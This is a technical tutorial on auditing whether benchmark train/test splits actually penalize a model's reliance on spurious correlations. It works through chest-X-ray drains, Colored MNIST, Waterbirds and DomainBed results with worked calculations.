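# Auditing whether benchmark splits test reliance on spurious correlations

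## What a spurious-correlation benchmark claims to measure

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A model that relies on such a link can score well in development and fail in use. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks, standard datasets with a fixed split into training and test data, on which a model that relies on the spurious cue should score badly. Some researchers who have checked these benchmarks report that on many popular ones, a model can rely on the cue throughout without scoring worse. Auditing a benchmark means testing whether a particular split of a particular dataset penalizes that reliance.

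Chest X-rays are the standard example. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air is trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Hospital archives therefore hold many X-rays of collapsed lungs that already have a drain in them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network trained on one such archive, a public collection of 112,120 frontal chest films from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 conditions. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that the collapsed lungs it missed were very often the ones without a drain. Those are the cases a clinic most needs to catch, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. A drain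 is also no help in diagnosis, because a doctor had to make the diagnosis before putting it in.

### The terms, applied to the X-rays

The *label* is the answer the model has to produce, such as "collapsed lung" or "no collapsed lung". A *feature* is any property of the input that is related to the label. A *core feature*, such as the visible edge of the shrunken lung, has the same relation to the label in all the settings of interest. The drain is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the archive, but its relation to the label depends on when patients get their X-rays and what else the hospital uses drains for. In an emergency department that X-rays patients on arrival, few patients with a new collapsed lung would have a drain, and the visible drains might mostly belong to patients being treated for something else.

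Core and spurious features also go by other names. *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists half a dozen variants, including content and style factors, causal and non-causal factors, and stable and non-stable features. In its model, the label depends only on the core features. The core and spurious features are correlated, and the correlation varies between data sources. It can arise because either one causes the other or because something else causes both. In the drain example, the condition leads to the cue because a doctor inserts the drain to treat it.

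An *environment* is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital (much of the literature says "domain"). A *split* is a stated choice of training and test data, including which environments go on each side. Training on hospitals A and B and testing on C is one split, and training on A and C and testing on B is another. A conclusion about one does not apply to the other. A *group* is the set of examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so the X-rays fall into four groups: collapsed lungs with a drain, collapsed lungs without one, other X-rays with a drain, and other X-rays without one.

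*Empirical risk minimization* (ERM) is the technical name for ordinary training. Given $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and a loss $\ell$ that scores how wrong a prediction is, ERM looks for the model $f$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This average does not distinguish core features from spurious ones. If attending to the drain lowers the average loss, ERM favors a model that attends to it. Zhang and colleagues add that gradient descent, the usual way to minimize the loss, tends to produce models that rely on strong, simple correlations. The drain is a plastic tube, which is easier to detect than a faint lung margin. *In-distribution (ID) accuracy* is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, and *out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on data from a different distribution.

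### Three questions

Papers on this subject tend to conflate three questions that require different evidence: whether the data contain a spurious feature, whether a given model relies on it, and whether the split would reveal that reliance.

One can determine whether a dataset contains a spurious feature without a model, by learning how the data were collected and, for example, counting the scans with drains. *Reliance* is the extent to which a model's predictions depend on the spurious feature. It is a property of a particular trained model and is harder to establish. The radiologist's observation suggests reliance on drains but does not prove it, since Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also thought that the scans with drains had better labels, which would help any model on those scans. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, provided stronger evidence by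 assembling test images in which the presence of a drain did not match the diagnosis. A model trained in the ordinary way ranked those images worse than chance, which is hard to explain unless its predictions depended on the drain.

Whether a split would reveal reliance depends on the training and test data together, and this is the question an audit answers. An example with invented numbers shows how much its answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. A crude classifier looks only for a drain, and three hospitals each have 1,000 X-rays, half of which show a collapsed lung.

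| Hospital | Collapsed lungs with a drain | Other X-rays with a drain | Accuracy of the drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 85% |
| B | 450 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 92.5% |
| C | 50 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 45% |

The classifier relies completely on the drain in all three rows. When it is trained on A and tested on B, its accuracy rises by 7.5 points, so it looks like a model that generalizes well. It would even beat a model that uses the lung itself and is right 88% of the time in every hospital. Relying on the drain lowers accuracy only when the test set comes from C. The archive from A contains the spurious feature whichever hospital is used for testing, so finding that feature doesn't show whether a split tests reliance on it.

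Something similar happens with real models. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) measured reliance and OOD accuracy separately for question-answering models trained on SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about short passages. For each of five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut solves and those it does not, and computed how much lower a model's accuracy was on the second group. They used this drop to rank the models by reliance, then compared that ranking with the rankings from five OOD datasets using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

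Ranking the models by ID accuracy agreed with the reliance ranking at 0.70. Ranking them by accuracy on an OOD dataset agreed at 0.75 for NewsQA, 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, so ID accuracy was better than either of the last two for finding the model least dependent on shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues attribute this partly to shortcuts that training and test sets share, as at hospital B. That explanation fits SearchQA, since a model trained on it relied on the same shortcuts about five times as heavily as one trained on SQuAD. It doesn't fit TriviaQA as well, because training on TriviaQA encouraged the shortcuts almost as strongly, but it was among the best datasets for detecting them.

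### Why a drop in OOD accuracy is not enough

A fall in accuracy on new data does not by itself show that a model relied on a spurious feature. Zhang and colleagues come close to assuming that it does. They note that 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, all lost more than 10% on ImageNet-V2, and then attribute poor performance in new domains to neural networks' tendency to exploit spurious correlations. But ImageNet-V2 is a second collection, built in the same way a decade later, with no obvious cue whose relation to the label has changed. The drop needs another explanation, or at least an argument that spurious correlations caused it.

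Lower accuracy on the new images can easily have other explanations. The images may be harder. For example, a hospital with sicker patients and portable machines produces blurrier films, on which every model does worse regardless of the cues it relies on. Researchers can distinguish difficulty from misleading cues by comparing many models, but not from one model's score. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset. They found that ID accuracy is a weak predictor of how a model will do on the images most models get wrong. On certain other images, models with higher ID accuracy do systematically worse.

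New kinds of noise, like harder images, can lower accuracy without changing what any cue predicts. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) corrupted test recordings with, for example, wind noise in the audio and defocus blur in the video, and every method they tried lost a good deal of accuracy.

Then there are the label frequencies. Suppose a model ignores drains entirely, catches 70% of collapsed lungs and correctly clears 98% of the other X-rays. If 10% of the X-rays at the training hospital show a collapsed lung, its accuracy there is

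$$0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90 \times 0.98 = 95.2\%.$$

At a hospital where the share is 40%, the same calculation gives 86.8%. The model has lost more than eight points even though it handles each type of image as before. Its predicted probabilities are also wrong, because, as Kina and Petersen point out, a model calibrated for one disease frequency needs recalibrating for another. Two hospitals may also define a collapsed lung differently, in which case part of the drop comes from disagreement between labelers.

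A single OOD score lumps all of this together. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) criticized the field's established evaluation methods for this and proposed breaking the error into components. A model can also rely on a spurious correlation without its score dropping, as the drain detector did at hospital B.

### The result that prompted the audits

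Domain generalization aims to train models on several environments so that they work in a new one. By 2020, researchers had proposed many algorithms for this, most with published gains over empirical risk minimization (ERM). For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) re-ran fourteen algorithms, including ERM, under identical conditions in DomainBed, a software testbed covering seven image datasets. For each dataset, they held out one environment for testing, trained on the rest, and tried twenty random hyperparameter settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

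Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also varied the rule for choosing among the twenty settings, because nobody in real use has labeled data from the unseen environment. One rule picks the setting that does best on held-out data from the training environments. Another holds out each training environment in turn. An "oracle" rule uses data from the test environment itself, which they did not regard as valid benchmarking but reported for comparison. The table gives ERM's average accuracy over all seven datasets next to that of CORAL, the strongest competing method, which pushes the internal features of different environments toward the same mean and covariance. The last two columns cover only Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose color correlates with the label to a degree that differs between environments. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which the same classifier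 is best in every environment.

| Rule for choosing settings | ERM, all seven | CORAL, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 66.6 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
| Held-out training environment | 63.2 | 65.0 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.7 | 69.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no algorithm beat carefully tuned ERM by more than one point on average. Their figures support this for two of the model-selection rules, but CORAL leads by 1.8 points when models are selected using a held-out training environment. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average by almost four points, more than changing the algorithm did. The algorithms' design also explains some of the similarity in results, since many of them become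 ERM when one setting is zero.

One reading is that the methods fail, and later work gives this some support. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine video, sound and other signals, and judged the gains of eight specialized methods over ERM to be marginal. That judgment is fair for sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% against 65.6% for ERM. But it understates the gains on kitchen videos, where the best methods improved on ERM by four to six points, and on motor faults, where the best method reached 78.2% against 69.9%.

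The other reading is that the benchmarks do not test what the methods are for. A method that removes reliance on a spurious feature can show an advantage only where that reliance harms performance. In the first version of the DomainBed paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) remarked that in every dataset except Colored MNIST the environment "likely bears no information about the true image-to-label mapping". This gives some support to the second reading, but it does not mean that every cue keeps the same relationship to the label. A fox is still a fox when the backgrounds switch, even though the background may no longer predict the label. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue for this reading directly in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a change of data exposes reliance on spurious features, and argue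 that most of the leading OOD datasets appear not to meet them.

DomainBed's results give the second reading some support. Under the oracle rule, IRM beats ERM by about ten points on Colored MNIST, the one dataset that varies a cue's relation to the label by design, and trails ERM on the other six. A useless method would not show that pattern. But the advantage shrinks to half a point when settings are chosen using held-out training data, so in practice IRM fails on Colored MNIST too. Both readings can be true. Pretraining complicates the comparison further, because outside the two digit datasets every DomainBed model started from a network already trained on ImageNet. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) objects that the standard definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, and some of ERM's strength may come from the pretraining images.

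Psychologists would call this a dispute about construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers say it does. An arithmetic exam made up of long word problems may rank pupils by reading ability rather than arithmetic. Similarly, a spurious-correlation benchmark lacks construct validity if a model can rise in its rankings without relying less on the spurious feature.

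## Stating the condition that the split must meet

An audit starts with the benchmark's claim, written as a sentence with four blanks: after training on *this pool of data*, a model that relies on *this spurious feature* will score worse on *this test data* than a model that uses only *these core features*. For the chest X-rays, the pool is hospital A, the spurious feature is the drain, the test data come from hospital C, and the core feature is the edge of the lung. If the test data come from hospital B instead, the claim is false, though it sounds just as plausible.

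### Filling in the blanks

A benchmark's documentation normally specifies the training pool and the test data. The table lists four of the standard splits that Salaudeen and colleagues used in their study of aggregation.

| Benchmark | Task | Training pool | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | Name the animal in a camera-trap photo | Camera locations L38, L43 and L100 | Location L46 |
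| PACS | Name the object in a picture | Photos, paintings and cartoons | Sketches |
| VLCS | Name the object in a photo | VOC2007, Caltech101 and SUN09 collections | LabelMe collection |
| Chest X-rays | Finding or no finding | CheXpert, ChestXray8, PadChest and VinDr-CXR archives | MIMIC-CXR-JPG archive |

The core and spurious features are harder to name for some benchmarks. For Terra Incognita, Salaudeen and colleagues give daylight as an example of a spurious cue, and the core feature is presumably the animal's body. For PACS, an auditor might propose color and texture as the spurious features and outline as the core one. But outlines look different in sketches and photos, so the supposed core feature may not have stayed the same either. VLCS combines four photo collections, and it isn't obvious which cue should predict the label in three of them and mislead in the fourth. Such a benchmark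 can still be a good test of whether a model generalizes to new data, but it doesn't yet come with a claim about spurious features that anyone could check.

Once the auditor has a candidate cue, it is worth recording how often the cue agrees with the label in the training pool and in the test data. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the complement of the training figure, the rate of *bias-conflicting* examples, where the cue points to the wrong label. A learner can use these examples to avoid relying on the cue. Hospital A has 150 of them per 1,000 X-rays: 100 collapsed lungs without a drain and 50 X-rays with a drain but no collapsed lung. The same paper separates changes in how common each label is from changes in what the inputs with a given label look like. Claims about spurious features concern the second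 kind. If collapsed lungs become twice as common and nothing else changes, the share of them with a drain stays the same.

Writing the numbers down can be enough to expose a gap in the claim. WILDS-FMoW is a benchmark of satellite images in which the mix of labels differs between African and other regions, so a model could use signs of the region as a cue. The test images differ from the training images mainly in being several years newer. *Spawrious* (2023) points out that this tests generalization to new data but does not reverse the spurious correlations in the training images. The cue may therefore predict the label about as well in the test images as in the training images.

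### Two predictors on the same test data

Let $P$ be the distribution of the training pool and $Q$ the distribution of the test data. Write $f_P$ for the most accurate predictor on $P$ that may use every feature, and $f_{\text{core}}$ for the most accurate one that may use only core features. In their paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues treat a split as *well-specified* when

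$$\mathrm{acc}_Q(f_P) < \mathrm{acc}_Q(f_{\text{core}}),$$

and as misspecified when using all the correlations in the training data does no such harm.

The inequality compares two accuracies on the test data and does not use ID accuracy, so the definition avoids much of the trouble with drops in OOD accuracy. If the new X-rays are blurry, both predictors lose accuracy, but the blur alone is no reason to expect $f_P$ to fall below $f_{\text{core}}$.

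The three invented hospitals illustrate the definition and show that $f_P$ need not be the crude drain detector. Suppose that a model reading only the lung is right on 88% of the collapsed lungs and 88% of the other X-rays at every hospital, and that its mistakes are unrelated to drains. At hospital A, a slightly more accurate rule is to diagnose a collapsed lung if the model's reading is positive or a drain is present. This rule misses a collapsed lung only when the reading is negative and there is no drain, which happens for $0.20 \times 0.12 = 2.4\%$ of collapsed lungs. It correctly clears $0.90 \times 0.88 = 79.2\%$ of the other X-rays, so its average accuracy across the two groups is 88.4%. No other rule based on the reading and the presence of a drain is more accurate at A, so this one is $f_P$.

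| Hospital | Drain alone | Lung alone ($f_{\text{core}}$) | Either sign ($f_P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (training) | 85% | 88% | 88.4% |
| B | 92.5% | 88% | 91.2% |
| C | 45% | 88% | 79.8% |

The split is well-specified when a model trained on A is tested on C, but not when it is tested on B. Using the drain lowers the score at C by about 8 points, much less than the 43 points separating the drain detector from the lung model. The 8-point drop is the relevant figure for an audit, since a competent learner trained on A would not ignore the lung. It is still far larger than the 0.4 points that the drain adds at A.

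The definition assumes, among other things, that the core features keep the same relation to the label in both places, so that $f_{\text{core}}$ is a fair standard in each. If doctors at hospital C label faint cases differently, the lung model's 88% no longer applies there, and the comparison has to use the model's actual score at that hospital.

The right-hand side of the inequality should also be the accuracy of the core-only predictor, not the highest accuracy anyone could get on the test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial cue to clinical data and flipped its relation to the label in the test environment. When the cue was extremely strong, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance on the flipped data. The paper used results on the data without the cue to represent an ideal model that ignores it, and even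 methods designed for new environments did poorly by comparison. But an "oracle" model did exceptionally well on the flipped data by relying entirely on the flipped cue, so a top score there doesn't show that a model has learned the core features.

Finally, the definition concerns the best possible predictors, while real models learn from limited data. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a model trained on a variant of Colored MNIST with the color removed scored 82.0% OOD after 500 training examples, against 69.0% for ERM. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 93.0% and 90.0%. The gap shrank from 13 points to 3 on the same kind of data, so its size in any one experiment partly reflects how much data the models had. The paper also argues that removing a spurious correlation is more tractable when the cue is simple and its relation to the label shifts strongly, as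 in Colored MNIST, than when the shifts are subtle and involve many dimensions. A well-specified split guarantees that relying on the spurious feature hurts OOD performance, but not that any method could learn from the training data which feature to avoid. A single training environment may contain no sign of which feature that is.

### The theorem and how much it proves

On most real datasets nobody knows $f_P$ or $f_{\text{core}}$, so it would help to have conditions on how the data change that imply the inequality. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) gave an early version of such conditions in a workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They studied when accuracy in a new environment can indicate whether a model has recovered the causal variables behind its data, which is much harder to measure. One condition they derived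 is that, in the test data, the non-causal correlations with the label either reverse or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio.

*Reversal* means that the cue now predicts the opposite label, as the drain does at hospital C, where it is more common among patients without a collapsed lung. *Attenuation* means that the cue still predicts the same label, but less reliably. Reversal is easier to recognize. Attenuation counts only if the cue becomes unreliable enough, and that threshold has to be calculated.

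*Towards externally valid machine learning*, Salaudeen's 2024 dissertation, described such requirements as construct validity conditions. The theorem in the 2025 paper gives conditions for a split to reveal reliance on spurious correlations. When those conditions hold, in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy should not have a strong positive relation, which auditors can check across many models.

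How much an auditor can conclude from the theorem depends on whether its conditions are necessary or only sufficient, and the published descriptions differ. Salaudeen described them as "sufficient—and in some cases necessary" in the abstract for his March 2025 seminar, MIT LIDS's *Autonomy Tea Talk*. In the abstract of the finished paper, Salaudeen and colleagues describe them as "necessary and sufficient".

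If the conditions are sufficient, a split that meets them penalizes reliance, but they must also be necessary to show that a split that fails them does not. The paper's best-known conclusion, that most leading benchmarks are misspecified, depends on necessity. The paper infers from the strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy on these benchmarks that they fail the conditions, and from this failure that they are misspecified. If the conditions are only "in some cases necessary", a benchmark could fail them and still penalize reliance. An auditor who wants to be safe can treat the conditions as sufficient and check the two accuracies in the definition before calling a split misspecified.

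A misspecified split can also contain a very strong spurious correlation. Hospitals A and B both have one, and a model that will later be used at hospital C should ignore it. It is therefore too strong, taken literally, to say that benchmarks on which ID and OOD accuracy rise together "do not contain spurious correlations that models should ignore", as Salaudeen did in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

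### Colored MNIST's three splits

Colored MNIST is a good practice case because its agreement rates are set by design, so anyone can compute both sides of the inequality. The task is to classify handwritten digits as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but random label noise makes a digit's shape agree with its label only 75% of the time. Each digit also has one of two colors, which agrees with the label 90% of the time in one environment, 80% in another and 10% in the last. Holding out each environment in turn gives three splits.

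Shape is the core feature and color the spurious one. Given the label, the two are independent, so the best predictor adds up the evidence from each. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the shape suggests the upper half and $-1$ if it suggests the lower, let $c$ be the same for color, and let $p$ be color's rate of agreement in the training pool. With the two labels equally common, the log-odds that the label is "upper half" are

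$$s \ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} + c \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight on shape is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. When shape and color disagree, the one with the larger weight decides. Color decides if $p$ is above 75% or below 25%, though below 25% its meaning is inverted. Between those values, the best predictor gives the same answers as one without access to color.

If the 10% environment is the test set, color agrees with the label in $(90+80)/2 = 85\%$ of the training pool, assuming environments of equal size. Color's weight is $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, so the best predictor on the training pool follows color and is right 10% of the time on the test set, while a predictor that follows shape is right 75% of the time. The other two splits put the 10% environment in the training pool, where it cancels most of color's usefulness.

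| Test environment | Color agreement in the pool | Best predictor follows | Its OOD accuracy | Shape-only OOD accuracy | Well-specified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% | 75% | No |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% | 75% | No |
| 10% | 85% | Color | 10% | 75% | Yes |

So only one of the three standard splits tests reliance on color, although the dataset was made to test this. The three predicted accuracies average 53%, which is not representative of any of them.

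The limited published results fit this calculation. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, ERM averaged 51.5% on Colored MNIST when they chose settings on held-out training data. This is close to the calculated 53%, but the average alone is weak evidence because random guessing on every split would average 50%. Results by environment are more informative. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the baseline algorithms did poorly on the 10% environment and kept high accuracy on the other two, which matches the table.

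That paper also tried adding a fourth environment. When color had 70% agreement in the new environment, the worst result across environments stayed far from the typical one. When color instead pointed the wrong way 80% of the time (20% agreement), the results moved much closer together, with a standard deviation across environments in single digits. The same arithmetic explains both outcomes. With the 70% environment in the pool and the 10% environment held out, color's agreement in the pool is $(90+80+70)/3 = 80\%$. This is still above 75%, so the best predictor still follows color and fails. With the 20% environment instead, color's agreement in the pool is $(90+80+20)/3 \approx 63\%$, so the best predictor follows shape. It follows shape whichever of those four environments is held out.

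The second outcome does show a way to train robust models, since diverse training data made the shortcut unhelpful. But as a benchmark, the four-environment version no longer has a well-specified split. Every method that fits the pooled data well should get about 75%, so a method designed to remove reliance on color should have no advantage.

The relative sizes of the pooled environments matter as much as which environments are pooled. Testing on the 80% environment gives a training pool with 50% agreement only if the 90% and 10% environments are the same size. If the 90% environment supplies more than about 81% of the training images, agreement in the pool rises above 75% and the best predictor uses color instead of shape. It then gets 80% on the test set, five points more than shape. With equal sizes, the split is misspecified because the training data give no reason to follow color. Above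 the 81% threshold, they do, but the split is still misspecified because following color also works better on the test set. An auditor needs to know which problem the split has, since a new test set would fix the second but not the first.

Some reliance on color also doesn't affect accuracy. When color agrees with the label in 45% of the pool, it has a small negative weight, about $-0.20$. For a shape that suggests the upper half, the best estimate of the probability of "upper half" is 71% with the agreeing color and 79% with the other. Both are above 50%, so the answer is the same and accuracy doesn't change. But someone who used the probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which cases to send to a human, would be using color without knowing it.

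### How far the cue has to weaken

Suppose color agrees with the label 85% of the time in the training pool and with probability $q$ in the test data. The best predictor on the training pool follows color, so it is right on the test data with probability $q$, while a predictor that follows shape is right 75% of the time. The split is therefore well-specified whenever $q$ is below 75%.

| Color agreement in the test data ($q$) | Change from 85% in training | Color's accuracy minus shape's | Well-specified? |
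|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Stronger | +15 points | No |
| 80% | Attenuation | +5 points | No |
| 75% | Attenuation | 0 | No |
| 60% | Attenuation | −15 points | Yes |
| 50% | Color is useless | −25 points | Yes |
| 10% | Reversal | −65 points | Yes |

The correlation therefore does not have to reverse. At 60%, color still gives the correct label more often than not, but relying on it lowers accuracy by 15 points. A fall from 85% to 80% is also a real change, which a statistical test would confirm given enough data, but the split remains misspecified. A paper that shows only that the correlation differs between training and test data has not shown that its benchmark tests reliance.

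Aiming for a split that only just meets the condition is also a poor choice. At $q = 74\%$, the inequality holds by only one point. The comparison is also noisy, because it depends entirely on the images where shape and color give different answers, and exactly one of them is right on each of those. These images make up $0.75 - 0.5q$ of the test set, which is 38% at $q = 74\%$, 45% at $q = 60\%$ and 70% at $q = 10\%$. The gap reaches two standard errors with about 80 test images at $q = 60\%$, but needs about 15,000 at $q = 74\%$.

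Color either matches the label or doesn't, so the best predictor here follows one feature and overrules the other. With features that vary continuously it blends them, and the phrase "signal-to-noise ratio" has its usual meaning. Take two equally common labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The core feature is $y$ plus random noise, and the spurious feature is $t y$ plus random noise, where both noises are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The number $t$ is then the cue's signal-to-noise ratio in training. The best predictor takes the sign of

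$$x_{\text{core}} + t\,x_{\text{spurious}},$$

so it trusts the cue in proportion to $t$. Suppose that in the test data the cue's strength is $m$ instead of $t$ and the noise is as before. The predictor's accuracy becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1 + t m}{\sqrt{1 + t^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The core feature alone gives $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$. The split is well-specified when the fraction is below 1, that is, when

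$$m < \frac{\sqrt{1+t^2} - 1}{t}.$$

For a cue with $t = 2$, the threshold is about 0.62. If the cue's strength falls by half, to $m = 1$, the predictor still gets 91.0%, which is well above the accuracy of the core feature alone. At $m = 0.5$ it gets 81.4% and does worse than the core feature alone. The cue is still informative at that point, since on its own it would give the right answer 69% of the time, but the predictor weights it as though its strength were still 2.

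The threshold in this model is always less than $t/2$, so with the noise unchanged, a cue has to lose more than half its strength before relying on it does any harm. In Colored MNIST, a loss of less than a third is enough, since the correlation between color and label falls from 0.70 when they agree 85% of the time to 0.50 when they agree 75% of the time. How much a cue must weaken for a split to be well-specified therefore has to be worked out for each dataset, from how informative the core features are and how heavily the training data lead a model to weight the cue.

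## Counting the groups and reading their accuracy

In Colored MNIST, how often color agrees with the label was chosen when the dataset was built. On most other datasets, the auditor has to count the examples in each group. The counts go into a table with one row per group and separate columns for the training, validation and test data, because the group proportions can differ between them.

### The group table

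The usual practice case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study models that recognize an object by its background. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another, with oceans and lakes as "water" and two kinds of forest as "land". The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. *ExMap* (2024) lists the number of images in each group.

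| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Share with a matching background | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of waterbirds | 23% | 22% | 22% |

The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images and in exactly half of the 5,794 test images, where it doesn't help predict the bird. The share of waterbirds is nearly the same in both splits, so a difference in label frequencies can't explain much of a fall in accuracy.

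Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced the validation data to compare methods using stable settings, and they warn that tuning would be noisier on skewed data. But someone working on a real problem would normally set aside part of the training data for validation. A validation set of 1,199 images would then contain about 14 waterbirds on land, instead of the 133 in the validation column. Results on Waterbirds therefore assume a balanced validation set, which most users won't have.

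### Putting a number on the association

With two backgrounds and two kinds of bird, the percentages are enough. For more labels or more cue values, a common summary is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing the cue reduces uncertainty about the label. For a cue $A$ and a label $Y$ it is

$$I(A;Y)=\sum_{a,y} p(a,y)\,\log\frac{p(a,y)}{p(a)\,p(y)},$$

which is zero exactly when the two are independent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared twelve datasets using a normalized version,

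$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)},$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a variable is on its own. This gives 1 for a perfect correlation. From the counts above, Waterbirds scores 0.67 in the training data and 0 in the test data.

Mutual information doesn't show the direction of a correlation. Colored MNIST's 90% and 10% environments both score 0.53, even though the cue reverses between them. An auditor who compared only the scores would conclude that nothing had changed, so the agreement rates should always appear next to the score.

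Normalized mutual information is also low for rare cues. Suppose a word appears in 5% of texts, always with the same one of two equally common labels. A model would benefit from relying on the word, but its score is only 0.08. This may be why two papers classify MultiNLI differently. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs in which words like "never" tend to go with the label "contradiction". Sagawa and colleagues used it as an example of a spurious correlation. Yang and colleagues list it only under *attribute imbalance*, meaning that some cue values are much rarer than others, which they measure by the normalized entropy of the cue.

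Whether a split is well specified depends on the strength of the core features, which no measure of association between cue and label includes. For example, in a version of Waterbirds with equally common labels, suppose a model's yes-or-no answer from the bird alone is right 97% of the time, while the background matches the label only 95% of the time. The best predictor on the training data then follows the bird and ignores the background. The split has no reliance on the background to penalize, even though the association between background and label drops from very strong in training to zero in test.

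### New cue values and changed relations

Test data can contain cue values that never occurred in training, such as a desert background. Or the values can be familiar but go with different labels. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the former *diversity shift* and the latter *correlation shift*, and they give a formula for each. Let $z$ stand for the features that do not determine the label, let $S$ be the values of $z$ that occur only in the training distribution $P$ or only in the test distribution $Q$, and let $T$ be the values that occur in both. Then

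$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{S}\big|P(z)-Q(z)\big|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{T}\sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}\,\sum_{y}\big|P(y\mid z)-Q(y\mid z)\big|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps values that are rare on either side from counting for much.

In Colored MNIST, $z$ is the color. Both colors are equally common throughout, so the diversity shift is zero and the correlation shift equals the change in the agreement rate. The table shows this calculation for the three standard splits and two of the hypothetical test sets from the previous section.

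| Color agreement, training pool to test data | Correlation shift | Well-specified? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 10% | 0.75 | Yes |
| 45% to 90% | 0.45 | No |
| 50% to 80% | 0.30 | No |
| 85% to 60% | 0.25 | Yes |
| 85% to 80% | 0.05 | No |

A correlation shift of 0.45 can leave one split misspecified, while a shift of 0.25 is enough for another. $D_{\text{cor}}$ measures how far the relation between the cue and the label moved, not whether the training data gave a model any reason to follow the cue or whether the cue moved in a direction that lowers accuracy. If $D_{\text{cor}}$ is zero, the split can't be testing reliance on a cue whose relation to the label changed. A large value is only a reason for the auditor to compare the two accuracies.

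On real images nobody can list the values of $z$, so Ye and colleagues estimate the two quantities in stages. They train a network to predict from an image and its label whether the pair comes from the training or the test environment. The features useful for this prediction are those whose joint distribution with the label differs between the environments. They then estimate the density of those features in each environment, sort them into $S$ and $T$ by whether the product of the densities is close to zero, and approximate the integrals by sampling. Most of the datasets they measured have one kind of shift and very little of the other. PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 (microscope images of tissue from several hospitals) show mainly diversity shift, while Colored MNIST, a modified CelebA and NICO (photographs of objects in different contexts) show mainly correlation shift.

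For PACS and Terra Incognita, this supports the suspicion that the benchmark measures generalization to new kinds of images rather than reliance on a misleading cue. But the procedure doesn't stop the network from using core features, so a change in the outlines in PACS would also count toward the estimated shift. The ImageNet-V2 result is harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues found a non-trivial correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, though people can hardly see any difference between the two. This gives some support to the view that spurious correlations contribute to the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-V2. But the estimate doesn't identify a specific cue to check, and a difference in how people labeled borderline images could also produce the measured shift.

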